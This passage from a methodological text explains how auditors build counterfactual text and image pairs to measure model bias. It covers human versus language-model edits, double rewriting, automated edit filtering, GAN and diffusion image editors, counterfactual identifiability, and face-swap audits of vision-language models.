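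Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every text close to the original. The same applies to a counterfactual audit. If five ways of making a letter sound working-class don't change a model's decision, a sixth still might.

### Cost and repetition

Workers spent about five minutes on each film review and earned 65 cents for it, and the whole study cost $10,778. The experts took one to three minutes per example for most datasets and fifteen for one that required grammatical analysis. At one to three minutes each, a thousand edits take between 17 and 50 hours. This is practical for one audit, but less so if auditors have to repeat it for every attribute and type of document.

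When two workers edited the same review, they mostly changed different passages. On average, both workers had changed 25.5% of the positions that either had changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. Kaushik and colleagues kept one of the two versions at random. An auditor has good reason to keep both, since a model that responds to the attribute itself should react similarly to both versions.

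The editors often used the same techniques, although they chose different passages. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the edits in two crowdsourced collections by type. In a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 1,866 edits replaced a phrase, 1,737 replaced individual words and only 44 deleted something. They then trained classifiers on one type of edit and tested them on others. A classifier trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the negation edits, so training on insertions alone had reduced accuracy on them. The crowdsourced edits also strengthened a known flaw in the inference data, the association between negation words and contradiction.

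A narrow set of edits can distort an audit's result, even though the audit doesn't train the model. Suppose a refund model's approval rate falls by 12 percentage points when complaints contain insults, but doesn't change when they express anger in curt sentences. The measured effect of anger is 10.8 points if 90% of the editors make complaints angry by adding insults, but 6 points if half of them do. The result therefore depends on the editors' habits, which may not match how angry customers write. Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling each edit by type in advance, which would let an auditor report the two effects separately.

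Software can also help people vary their edits while leaving the final wording to them. *CORE* (2022) describes earlier proposals to show crowd workers suggestions from a generative model, or even randomly chosen words, to help them write better and more varied examples.

### What language models change without being asked

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits by people with edits by three language models. The task was to turn sexist or hateful posts into harmless ones and vice versa, with as few changes as possible. One original post read "I do not like female engineering teachers". ChatGPT made it harmless by rewriting it to express no preference between female and male teachers. Polyjuice, an older program built to generate counterfactuals, produced "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. Polyjuice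 also returned nothing for 553 of 1,244 sexist posts. ChatGPT sometimes gave a stock refusal, and Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, sometimes returned the post unchanged.

The researchers judged the edits by how well they worked as training data. Human edits worked best for detecting hate speech in new datasets, with ChatGPT's a close second. A mixture of human and machine edits worked best for detecting sexism. The machine edits were less useful mainly because many didn't change a hateful post enough to make it harmless. In an audit, edits like these shrink the measured effect.

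Rewriters can also change too much. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a refund model treats students and pensioners differently, and starts from this invented message: "im a student and the kettle in my dorm dont work. can i get a refund". The auditor asks a language model to make the writer a pensioner. A careful editor would replace "student" with "pensioner" and "dorm" with "flat". A language model might return any of these instead:

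| Rewrite | Unwanted change |
|---|---|
| "I'm a pensioner and the kettle in my flat doesn't work. Can I get a refund?" | Better grammar |
| "im a pensioner and the kettle in my flat dont work. i bought it in march and use it every day. can i get a refund" | Added length and new facts |
| "im a pensioner and im afraid the kettle in my flat dont work. could i please get a refund" | Politer tone |
| "im not a student and the kettle in my dorm dont work. can i get a refund" | A negation, with the rest left unrevised |

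If the refund model favours polite or well-spelled messages, the first and third rewrites will make it appear to favour pensioners. The last rewrite omits that the writer is a pensioner and leaves a non-student living in a dorm.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, found several such errors when they asked three open models to edit texts in six languages. The models had to change a sentence's topic, or the relationship between two sentences, so that a classifier would give a different answer. The researchers describe four recurring errors:

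- *Copy-paste*: the model returned the text unchanged, in 6.7% of the topic edits and 2.1% of the inference edits.
- *Negation*: it inserted a word such as "not" and kept the rest, which often left the correct label as it was.
- *Inconsistency*: it added something that contradicted the remaining text, for example by saying both that an event had happened and that it had been prohibited.
- *Language confusion*: it answered in the wrong language, usually English, most often when the researchers had asked for a language such as Arabic or Swahili.

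A program can catch texts that are unchanged or in the wrong language, but catching the other two errors requires a reader who understands the text. Stronger models probably make all four errors less often.

Wang and colleagues also found that many edits changed the classifier's answer without changing the true topic, so a flipped decision doesn't prove that an edit worked. And if an auditor kept only the edits that flipped the decision, the flip rate would be 100% whatever the attribute's real influence.

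### Rewriting twice

Better instructions don't fully prevent unwanted changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to alter one attribute and "change *nothing* else", but it still corrected nearly all the typos. They expect the rewriter to make such changes, so their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, compares texts that both contain them.

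They developed it to study *reward models*, which score the responses of a language model and help determine what its training encourages. The method works as follows:

1. Collect texts and label each one according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each text with the attribute reversed.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
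4. Score the two rewrites, and leave the original out of the comparison.

Let *R* be the score, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be the rewrite of text *y* in which the attribute has the value *w*, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each text then contributes one difference:

- if *y* has the attribute: *δ* = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))
- if *y* lacks it: *δ* = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

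In both cases, *δ* is the version with the attribute minus the version without it. The average of *δ* over all the texts estimates the attribute's effect.

Suppose the attribute truly adds 0.1 to the score, while the rewriter's polish adds 0.4. An original without the attribute scores 2.0.

| Version | Attribute | Polished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | yes | yes | 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.5 |
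| Second rewrite | no | yes | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.5, five times the true effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1. The second rewrite doesn't add another 0.4, because the first one has already corrected the grammar.

An original that has the attribute scores 2.1, and its first rewrite, which lacks the attribute, scores 2.4. The single comparison gives 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3, which has the wrong sign. If the sample has equal numbers of texts with and without the attribute, using edits in both directions corrects this, because averaging −0.3 with the 0.5 from texts without the attribute gives the correct effect, 0.1. If texts without the attribute make up 80% of the sample, the plain average is 0.34. Weighting both directions equally would fix that, but it wouldn't help if one kind of text had more mistakes to correct.

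Reber and colleagues built their main experiment around that last case. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The effect should be practically zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of the vowel at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at zero. Reviews that began with a consonant had no added typos. If rewriting them to begin with a vowel left their scores unchanged, averaging the single-rewrite estimates from both directions would still give −1.0. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the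 researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Factual changes can cancel out in the same way. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make another review begin with a vowel. The second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend", so the relationship had ended in both compared versions.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how a review's length affected a sentiment classifier. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, as expected, and the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero only when long reviews in the sample were mostly positive. A single rewrite can be good enough if the model under test doesn't respond to the traces the rewriter leaves in the text.

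Many researchers suspected leading reward models of favouring long answers. Double rewriting found a much smaller effect of length in these models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. The choice of method can therefore decide whether an audit reports a serious bias. The result doesn't prove that double rewriting is right, because nobody knows the true effect in those models.

### When the traces don't cancel

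Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a text into the attribute *W*, the features *Z* that the rewriter never changes and the features *ξ* that it may change. The first assumption is that the rewriter's changes to *ξ* don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

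*R* = *R*₁(*W*, *Z*) + *R*₂(*ξ*)

The average of *R*₂ is then the same for both rewrites, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter's side effects differ by direction. Asked to make an answer more helpful, a language model may add explanations, but it may not remove as many when asked to make the answer less helpful. Suppose these side effects add 0.4 to the score when the rewriter adds helpfulness and 0.1 when it removes helpfulness. In the earlier example, the two rewrites would score 2.5 and 2.1, and the estimate would be 0.4 instead of 0.1. Starting from texts that are already helpful gives the same wrong estimate, so averaging doesn't correct it. In an audit of race or gender, this is the most worrying failure, because a warmer tone in letters rewritten for women would remain after the second rewrite.

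A smaller error arises if the second rewrite polishes the text further. If this raises the total gain from 0.4 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.0 for originals without the attribute and 0.2 for originals with it. These errors cancel in a balanced sample.

The second assumption fails if the attribute matters more in some kinds of text than in others. For example, a model might penalise a dialect only in messages with poor spelling. Both rewrites have good spelling, so the comparison would show no effect, even though dialect users who misspell words get worse answers. Double rewriting measures the effect in machine-polished text, so the auditor needs a reason to think the effect is the same in the text the deployed system receives.

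Some texts have no clear value of the attribute. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the final version asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to find such cases and excluded datasets in which the attribute was often undefined.

They also suggest a numerical test, which is to resample the texts so that the attribute coincides more or less often with another feature, such as complexity. The true effect stays the same, so a change in the estimate is a sign that the traces aren't cancelling. But the test can miss a difference between the two directions, because that would bias every sample's estimate by the same amount.

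### Filtering out bad edits

Double rewriting corrects the average but keeps the flawed edits, which can instead be rejected one by one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this rejection for audits that test whether a text classifier relies on superficial patterns in its training data. In natural language inference, for example, a second sentence that contains "no" or "never" often contradicts the first, so a classifier may learn to predict "contradiction" whenever such a word appears.

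Their system edits the pattern out and keeps the relationship between the sentences:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the sentences without the pattern, under instructions not to use a synonym as a substitute.
2. A short program checks that the pattern is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B, an open model from a different developer, decides how the new sentences are related, without being told the intended answer.
4. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o receives the reasons and a record of its earlier attempts, and tries again a limited number of times.

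The researchers then measured how far the accepted edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated answer. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average. The tests confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, another older, small language model, on six. Neither model showed a reliable effect for the tenth pattern, but the researchers had only 27 usable pairs for it, too few to rule out an effect.

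To check the filter, one graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted edits, half of them sentence pairs and half online comments labelled as toxic or not. The edits had removed the pattern in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. Given the sample size, the true rate of preserved labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. Five of the six edits that failed to preserve the label were sentence pairs, in which the rewrite had subtly weakened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Ravuru and Srivastava call these cases borderline, and a lenient reader would accept them.

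Even a few such failures can matter. "He never eats meat" contradicts "He ate a steak last night", but "He rarely eats meat" does not, so a classifier should become less confident of a contradiction after that edit. Suppose 10% of the edits weaken the meaning in this way, as the strict count for sentence pairs suggests, and the classifier rightly lowers its probability of a contradiction by 50 points each time. The average drop would be 5 points even if the classifier did not rely on the word "never", which is more than the 3-point minimum that the researchers set for a real effect. An auditor can check for this by having people review a larger sample and recalculating the effect from the edits they approve.

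The comparison is also between an original text and one written by GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's style could contribute to the result. In an experiment on film reviews, the system removed words such as "terrible" while keeping the review's sentiment, and the classifier's predictions moved by less than one point on average. Rewriting alone therefore seems to have little effect on BERT, at least for reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property fixed, and that the system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit for any one of them.

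### Choosing an editor

Machine edits are much cheaper than human edits. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. At the rate that Kaushik and colleagues paid, having people edit each review once would cost $16,250 and take about 2,000 hours, not counting time or money spent checking the results. An audit that looks for an effect of one or two percentage points may need thousands of pairs, which few auditors could pay people to write.

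People don't necessarily produce more natural pairs than language models. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from versions that people had edited, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sentence pairs, BERT did only a little better or slightly worse than always choosing the more common answer. Human edits can therefore leave traces that a model could react to, especially if many workers use the same techniques. But people are less likely than language models to correct spelling without being asked, and they can be told to preserve a writer's mistakes. *People Make Better Edits* doesn't settle which source is better for an audit, because it tests how useful the edits are as training data, and an audit needs edits that change only one attribute.

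Machine edits carry a further risk if the rewriter and the audited model were trained on similar text, because they may share a stereotype. Asked to make a customer elderly, the rewriter might add that the customer finds the website confusing. If the audited model has the same association, it may treat the customer as less competent because of that added sentence, and the auditor will report an effect of age. A third model used to check the edit may not flag it if it has the same association too. A language model may also favour text in its own style. Ravuru and Srivastava cite earlier evidence that models can recognise and prefer their own writing, so they used one developer's model to write the edits and another's to judge them. Using different developers helps less if both models learned the same stereotype from the same websites.

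People have stereotypes too, and crowd workers from one country may share them. But the audited model is less likely to react to exactly the same details as human editors do, and an auditor can recruit editors who belong to the relevant group and know how its members write. That knowledge matters more than speed when the edit changes an attribute such as dialect or class.

An auditor who needs many pairs can use both people and a language model. People first edit a few hundred texts, using varied techniques and recording the technique used for each. A language model then edits those same texts and several thousand more. If the human and machine edits of the shared texts have similar effects on the audited model's decisions, the auditor has some reason to trust the larger set. If they don't, the auditor can quickly find out what the language model has been changing by reading the pairs with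 the largest disagreement.

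## Can a picture or a recording be changed in one respect only?

Even a small colour picture, 128 pixels wide and 128 high, consists of 49,152 numbers, and adding a beard changes thousands of them, so auditors usually make such edits with an image generator. They either shift the picture along a direction in the generator's internal space, or infer its background conditions under a causal model and regenerate it with a different attribute.

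### Moving along a direction

A generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z*, called a *latent code*, into a picture *G(z)*. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a common design, the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. After training on faces, neighbouring codes tend to produce similar faces, and moving the code in certain directions changes mainly one feature, such as age.

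Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used such directions to audit a classifier that detects smiles. They trained a GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and trained another network to estimate the latent code of a given photograph. To find the direction for makeup, they took 800 codes for faces with the label "heavy makeup" and 800 for faces without it, and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction *d* points straight across that boundary. The edited face is

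*G*(*z* + *λd*)

with *λ* between −1 and 1. Positive values add makeup and negative values remove it.

Directions for different attributes can overlap. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found that shortening a face's hair in this way also made the face look more masculine. They corrected the direction by removing the part it shared with the others. Suppose a latent code has only two numbers, the score for long hair rises along (1, 0), and the score for looking female rises along (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction raises the female score by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction gives a new hair direction:

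(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

A step along this direction still raises the hair score, by 0.64, but leaves the female score unchanged (0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0). The correction covers only attributes the researchers have scored, and the calculated score it holds constant may not match what people see in the picture.

### Regenerating under a causal model

The other approach applies abduction, action and prediction, the three steps of the earlier salary example, to a whole picture. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, write a picture as

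*x* = *g*(*ε*, *pa*)

Here *pa*, short for "parents", lists the attributes that help determine the picture, such as whether the person is smiling, and *ε* stands for everything else. The editor infers *ε* from the original, replaces *pa* with the new attributes *pa\** and computes *x\** = *g*(*ε*, *pa\**).

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) edits photographs with a *diffusion model*, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Running this process in reverse on a photograph yields the noise from which the model would have produced it. The system then changes the attributes and regenerates the picture from the same noise. It contains equations that link the attributes, so changing a person's gender or age can also change their beard or baldness.

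The user has to give the editing software a diagram of which attributes affect which others. If the diagram has an arrow from gender to beards, changing a man to a woman also removes his beard, and the audit's result includes the effect of the beard. Without the arrow, the beard stays. The diagram therefore determines whether the edit also changes the attributes that depend on gender or holds all else equal, so an auditor who uses someone else's diagram also adopts their choice of estimand.

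*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) describes two opposite ways regeneration can fail. A network that has learned only to rebuild its input may ignore the requested attribute and return the original, because the inferred *ε* already contains all the information needed to rebuild it. The inferred *ε* can also retain traces of the old attribute, which show up in the edited picture. Wu and colleagues address the first problem by training the editor to produce pictures that resemble real ones with the requested attribute. This could undermine an audit that needs all else equal, because the editor may change other attributes too. If most women in the training photographs wear makeup, a man whom the editor turns into a woman will look more typical with makeup, so this training encourages the editor to add it.

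### How correlated photographs distort an edit

A generator learns which features occur together in its training pictures. Denton and colleagues balanced their samples so that the other directions would not also change smiling or gender, but moving along the makeup direction still sometimes lengthened a person's hair or removed a beard. All of these features vary with gender in the celebrity photographs used for training.

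Monteiro and colleagues measured this problem in pictures of coloured handwritten digits, where they could control the correlation between digit and colour. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, and used it to change the digit while keeping the colour. In one version of the training data, colour was unrelated to the digit. In the others, each digit had its own narrow range of colours; sevens, for example, were purple. They also tried *resampling*, which repeats rare combinations of digit and colour until they are as common as the rest.

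| Training pictures | Average colour error | Error with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unrelated to digit | 1.3% | not needed |
| Colour follows digit, with 1% random exceptions | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Colour follows digit, with no exceptions | 10.7% | 6.4% |

The errors are percentages of the full colour scale. The 8.5% figure varied widely between training runs, but the pattern has a simple explanation. When one picture in a hundred has a random colour, the data contain a few red sevens, which resampling can repeat. Without any red sevens in the data, the network has to produce one with no examples to learn from.

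Women with beards are rare in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor whose user switches named concepts such as "smiling" on or off. An external classifier detected the requested change in 97.9% of edits that added a smile. When the researchers asked for beards on women, it detected the change in only 1.3%, because training on data where the combination was rare had led the editor to suppress it. An older editor succeeded in 74.8% of cases, but it pasted on facial hair that looked artificial.

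Neither editor would give an auditor valid pairs. Suppose a hiring model scores women with beards 20 points lower. If only 1.3% of the newer editor's edits add a beard and the rest have no effect, the auditor measures a gap of about 0.3 points and clears the model. With the older editor, the measured gap mixes the effects of the beard and the visible artifacts. Oueslati and colleagues count the newer editor's suppression of beards as an advantage because it keeps explanations realistic. But some women do have beards, and an auditor can't test how a model treats them using an editor that can't draw them.

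Comparing pixels wouldn't have exposed the suppressed edits, because they changed the pictures by an average of 0.018 on the researchers' scale, slightly more than the successful smile edits did (0.016). An auditor therefore has to check that the attribute itself has changed.

### Three tests for an image editor

Judea Pearl and David Galles proved in 1998 that counterfactuals in every causal model have three properties. Monteiro and colleagues turned these into tests that don't require knowing the correct edited picture. Let *f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa\**) be the editor's output when given a picture *x* with attributes *pa* and asked for attributes *pa\**. Let *Pa* be a function that reads the attributes from a picture.

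- *Composition*: requesting the attributes a picture already has changes nothing, so *f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa*) = *x*.
- *Effectiveness*: the edited picture has the requested attributes, so *Pa*(*f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa\**)) = *pa\**.
- *Reversibility*: undoing the edit restores the original, so *f*(*f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa\**), *pa\**, *pa*) = *x*.

A sham edit tests composition, and the distance between the original picture *x* and the output measures how much the editing process alone changes the picture. Reversibility applies only if a picture and its attributes determine everything else. It doesn't apply to removing sunglasses from a photograph of someone, because the photograph doesn't show the person's eye colour, so many different pictures without the sunglasses are equally possible.

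These results are for editors that changed the digit in pictures where digit and colour were unrelated. Composition and reversibility errors measure distance from the original picture, so lower is better.

| Editor | Composition error | Edits showing the requested digit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original picture | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the original and draws a new digit | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
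| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

An editor that does nothing scores perfectly on composition and reversibility because it always returns the original. It does badly on effectiveness, showing the requested digit only about one time in ten, when that digit was already there. An editor that draws an unrelated picture of the requested digit does well on effectiveness but fails the other two tests. An auditor therefore needs all three results, and a report that an editor "preserves identity" is of little use without evidence that it also made the requested change.

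Making edits more effective can increase the composition error. Monteiro and colleagues edited photographs of faces using a generator with 42 groups of internal variables. When they inferred all 42 groups from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7, but the edits often failed to change the smile as requested. Inferring only eight groups raised the effectiveness score from 0.85 to 0.93 out of 1, but it also raised the composition error to 20.9.

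Effectiveness also depends on the classifier used as *Pa*. When Monteiro and colleagues trained that classifier on digits whose colour was correlated with their value, its accuracy on unbiased pictures fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling raised it to 96.7%. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't use the audited model to judge whether an edit worked. If the model recognises women by their long hair, an edit meant to turn a man into a woman will pass even if it only lengthens the hair.

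### Why an editor can pass all three and still be wrong

The three properties hold in every causal model, including wrong ones. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs tilt their heads to the left and half to the right by the same amounts, whether or not they wear a hat. One editor adds or removes a hat and leaves the head alone. Another also mirrors the tilt whenever it adds or removes a hat. Both return the original when nobody requests a change, both produce hats on request, and both restore the original when the edit is reversed. Both also turn the photographs without hats into a set that looks just like the photographs with hats. But they produce different pictures of the same person in a hat.

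This is the *identifiability* problem. A counterfactual is identifiable if all causal models that imply the same distribution of observed data also imply the same answer to the counterfactual question. With pictures, many models fit the data equally well but imply different answers.

Changing a face's apparent race also means choosing which jaw, nose and hairline in the new group correspond to the old ones. Mistakes in these choices are harder to notice than a mirrored head, because no photograph exists of the same person with another race to compare with the result.

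The size of the error depends on what the auditor reports. Suppose a model accepts everyone whose head tilts left and ignores hats. The editor that leaves heads alone gives a flip rate of 0%, and the mirroring editor gives 100%. The average difference is zero with both, because the mirroring editor's flips cancel. More generally, two editors that produce the same set of edited pictures from the same originals must give the same average difference. But to make a claim about one person, or about how many people's decisions would flip, the auditor needs the right edited picture for each original.

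De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, worked out conditions that leave only one answer. The main one is that the function *f* from background conditions *u* to pictures must be *monotone*. For any two sets of conditions *u*₁ and *u*₂ and the same attributes,

⟨*f*(*u*₁) − *f*(*u*₂), *u*₁ − *u*₂⟩ ≥ 0

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. For a single number, the condition means that the function preserves order. If one person's head tilts further left than another's when neither wears a hat, it also does when both wear one. The mirroring editor reverses this order, so it fails the condition. For whole pictures, the researchers obtain a monotone function through *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while minimizing the total squared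 distance moved. Under fairly general conditions there is exactly one such function.

The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the attributes and the rest of the picture, and it requires choosing a distribution for the background conditions. These assumptions make the answer unique, but the photographs can't confirm them. If an auditor picks a monotone editor, the result for each person depends on that choice as well as on the data.

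### Synthetic faces and human ratings

Denton and colleagues measured their smile classifier's sensitivity as the average of *f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*)) over generated faces. They also counted flips from "smiling" to "not smiling" separately from flips in the other direction. Altering several attributes that should be irrelevant, including makeup and apparent age, shifted the classifier's scores even though the mouth looked the same to the researchers. Sensitivity was greatest for faces near the classifier's threshold.

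The authors noted that when the score changes a lot, the classifier may be responding to makeup or to the hair and beard that changed with it. To tell these apart, they proposed asking people which differences they perceive in each pair, but left that for later work. They also chose not to edit gender, because the edit would only have changed a bundle of features associated with men or women in the celebrity photographs.

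Balakrishnan and colleagues collected such ratings on a large scale. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had earlier tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from African and Nordic countries, and found that the classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Balakrishnan and colleagues asked whether skin colour itself caused these mistakes.

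The researchers generated 13,000 faces. Five people answered each of eight questions about every face, including how fake it looked. The 520,000 ratings cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. The researchers used the ratings of 5,000 faces to find directions for skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes. The other 8,000 faces formed 1,000 sets of eight, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

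The researchers labeled each face by people's ratings, not by the generator's settings. If the generator was set to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man's. They removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces. They then estimated each attribute's effect on a classifier's errors while adjusting for the other rated attributes, so that an unintended change, such as a beard, would distort the result less.

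They tested two gender classifiers of their own, not the commercial ones. On the photographs of politicians, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all mattered. Women with short hair were especially likely to be misclassified.

Hair length can explain the difference, because it varied with skin colour among the politicians and almost no light-skinned woman had short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 60% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are:

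- dark-skinned women: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8%
- light-skinned women: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8%

The 9-point gap is a within-group effect, and the all-else-equal effect of skin colour is zero. The model makes more errors on dark-skinned women whichever effect the auditor reports, but the distinction matters for fixing the model. An auditor going by the photographs might add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one going by the synthetic faces might add short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

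The finding about skin colour is less secure than the finding about hair. The generator often added earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. A classifier that associates earrings with women would make fewer mistakes on those faces, which could hide a real disadvantage for dark-skinned women. The generator also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men. The raters had recorded facial hair but not earrings, so the analysis could adjust only for the beards.

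A later audit, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023), did find a difference between racial groups in another task. It tested three research models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering three racial groups and two genders, then varied each version's pose, lighting, age and expression. They collected 555,000 human ratings of the resulting 48,000 pairs of faces. All three models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. People found the pairs about equally similar across groups, so the models' lower accuracy is probably not due to the generator making harder pairs for some groups. The two studies don't conflict, because a model can classify gender equally well for two groups and still confuse individuals in one of them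 more often.

### Changing only the face in a real photograph

Fully synthetic faces may differ from the photographs a deployed system receives. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs and tried to change only the face. They chose 48 pictures of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. An image editor from Google made ten versions of each picture, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. It was instructed to preserve the clothing, pose, background, lighting, expression and approximate age. The audit compares the 480 edited pictures with one another and leaves out the originals, so traces that the editor leaves in every version can cancel, as they do when a language model rewrites a text twice.

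The researchers showed the pictures to five models that accept both images and text. In one task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the person who seemed to earn more, seemed better educated, or seemed safer to ask for directions. The models favoured men on income and women on safety. In 79% of the 45 pairings of groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group as the higher earner more than nine times out of ten.

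The prompt for these choices told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if such judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that complies shows that it knows the stereotypes, but not that it would use them in a decision. In another task, which was closer to a decision, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after receiving a picture and one of 50 short biographies for the occupation. Changing only the face shifted the recommendations, but the size and direction of the gaps varied between models and occupations. The largest gaps were for chief executives. Each occupation had 4,000 combinations of picture and biography, but all the pictures came from eight photographs, so the combinations provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated cases would.

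Chen and colleagues found that pixels inside the face changed by 0.141 on average and pixels outside it by 0.022, so the edits were mostly but not entirely confined to the face. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. Excluding those pictures barely affected which groups the models preferred to approach for directions.

Mirroring a picture from left to right works as a sham edit, since it leaves race and gender unchanged. In a multiple-choice task, mirroring changed 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers. The gaps between groups didn't change significantly, but a change in one person's estimated salary is weak evidence of bias when mirroring the picture can cause the same change.

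Another problem with editing only the face is that it can put a woman's face on a man's body. In the multiple-choice salary task, the gap between men and women was 12.9% overall, 11.2% where the new face matched the gender of the person in the original photograph, and 14.8% where it didn't. The researchers conclude that mismatched bodies don't explain most of the gap. However, the pictures with matching bodies are no longer pairs, because the men's faces appear in photographs originally of men and the women's in photographs originally of women. Clothing and pose can therefore differ along with the face.

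To see how much the surroundings matter, Chen and colleagues compared their results for Gemini with results on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary freely. They measured how far the answers for each group departed from the overall pattern. On salary, the ordinary photographs gave a departure about two and a half times as large for men and almost twice as large for women. On education, they gave a larger departure for white people but a smaller one for Black people. Uncontrolled surroundings can either exaggerate or hide a difference.

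The editor and one of the audited models come from the same company, so they may share stereotypes. However, Chen and colleagues report similar patterns in the multiple-choice tasks when they used other editors.

### Pictures generated from a description

An auditor can also generate each version separately instead of editing an original. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *VIGNETTE* to cover far more groups and situations than a set of edited photographs could. They combined social identities, based on features such as age, religion, nationality or disability, with 75 activities. The image generator FLUX produced each combination from a one-line description. The researchers then placed two people side by side to make more than 30 million paired images, and asked three models questions such as which person to hire as a cook.

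The two people in such an image can differ in more than identity. If the generator draws women cooking at home and men cooking in restaurants, a model that prefers the restaurant will choose the man without using his gender. The measured difference then reflects the generator's stereotype as well as the model's. Instructing the generator to show the same activity doesn't prevent this, because the kitchen, clothing and posture can still vary.

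Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. They checked the main trends with a second generator and with real photographs. The second generator is a good check for faults peculiar to the first, such as an unnatural skin texture that appears mainly on older faces. It is a weaker check for stereotypes, which both generators may share, and real photographs contain many of the same associations. If all three sources agree, the auditor has evidence that a model treats pictures of two groups differently when each group appears as it usually does in pictures. That is close to a within-group effect. To estimate an all-else-equal effect, the auditor would have to hold the scene fixed, as Chen and colleagues did, or have people rate the scenes and adjust for the differences.

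### Removing one sound from a mixture

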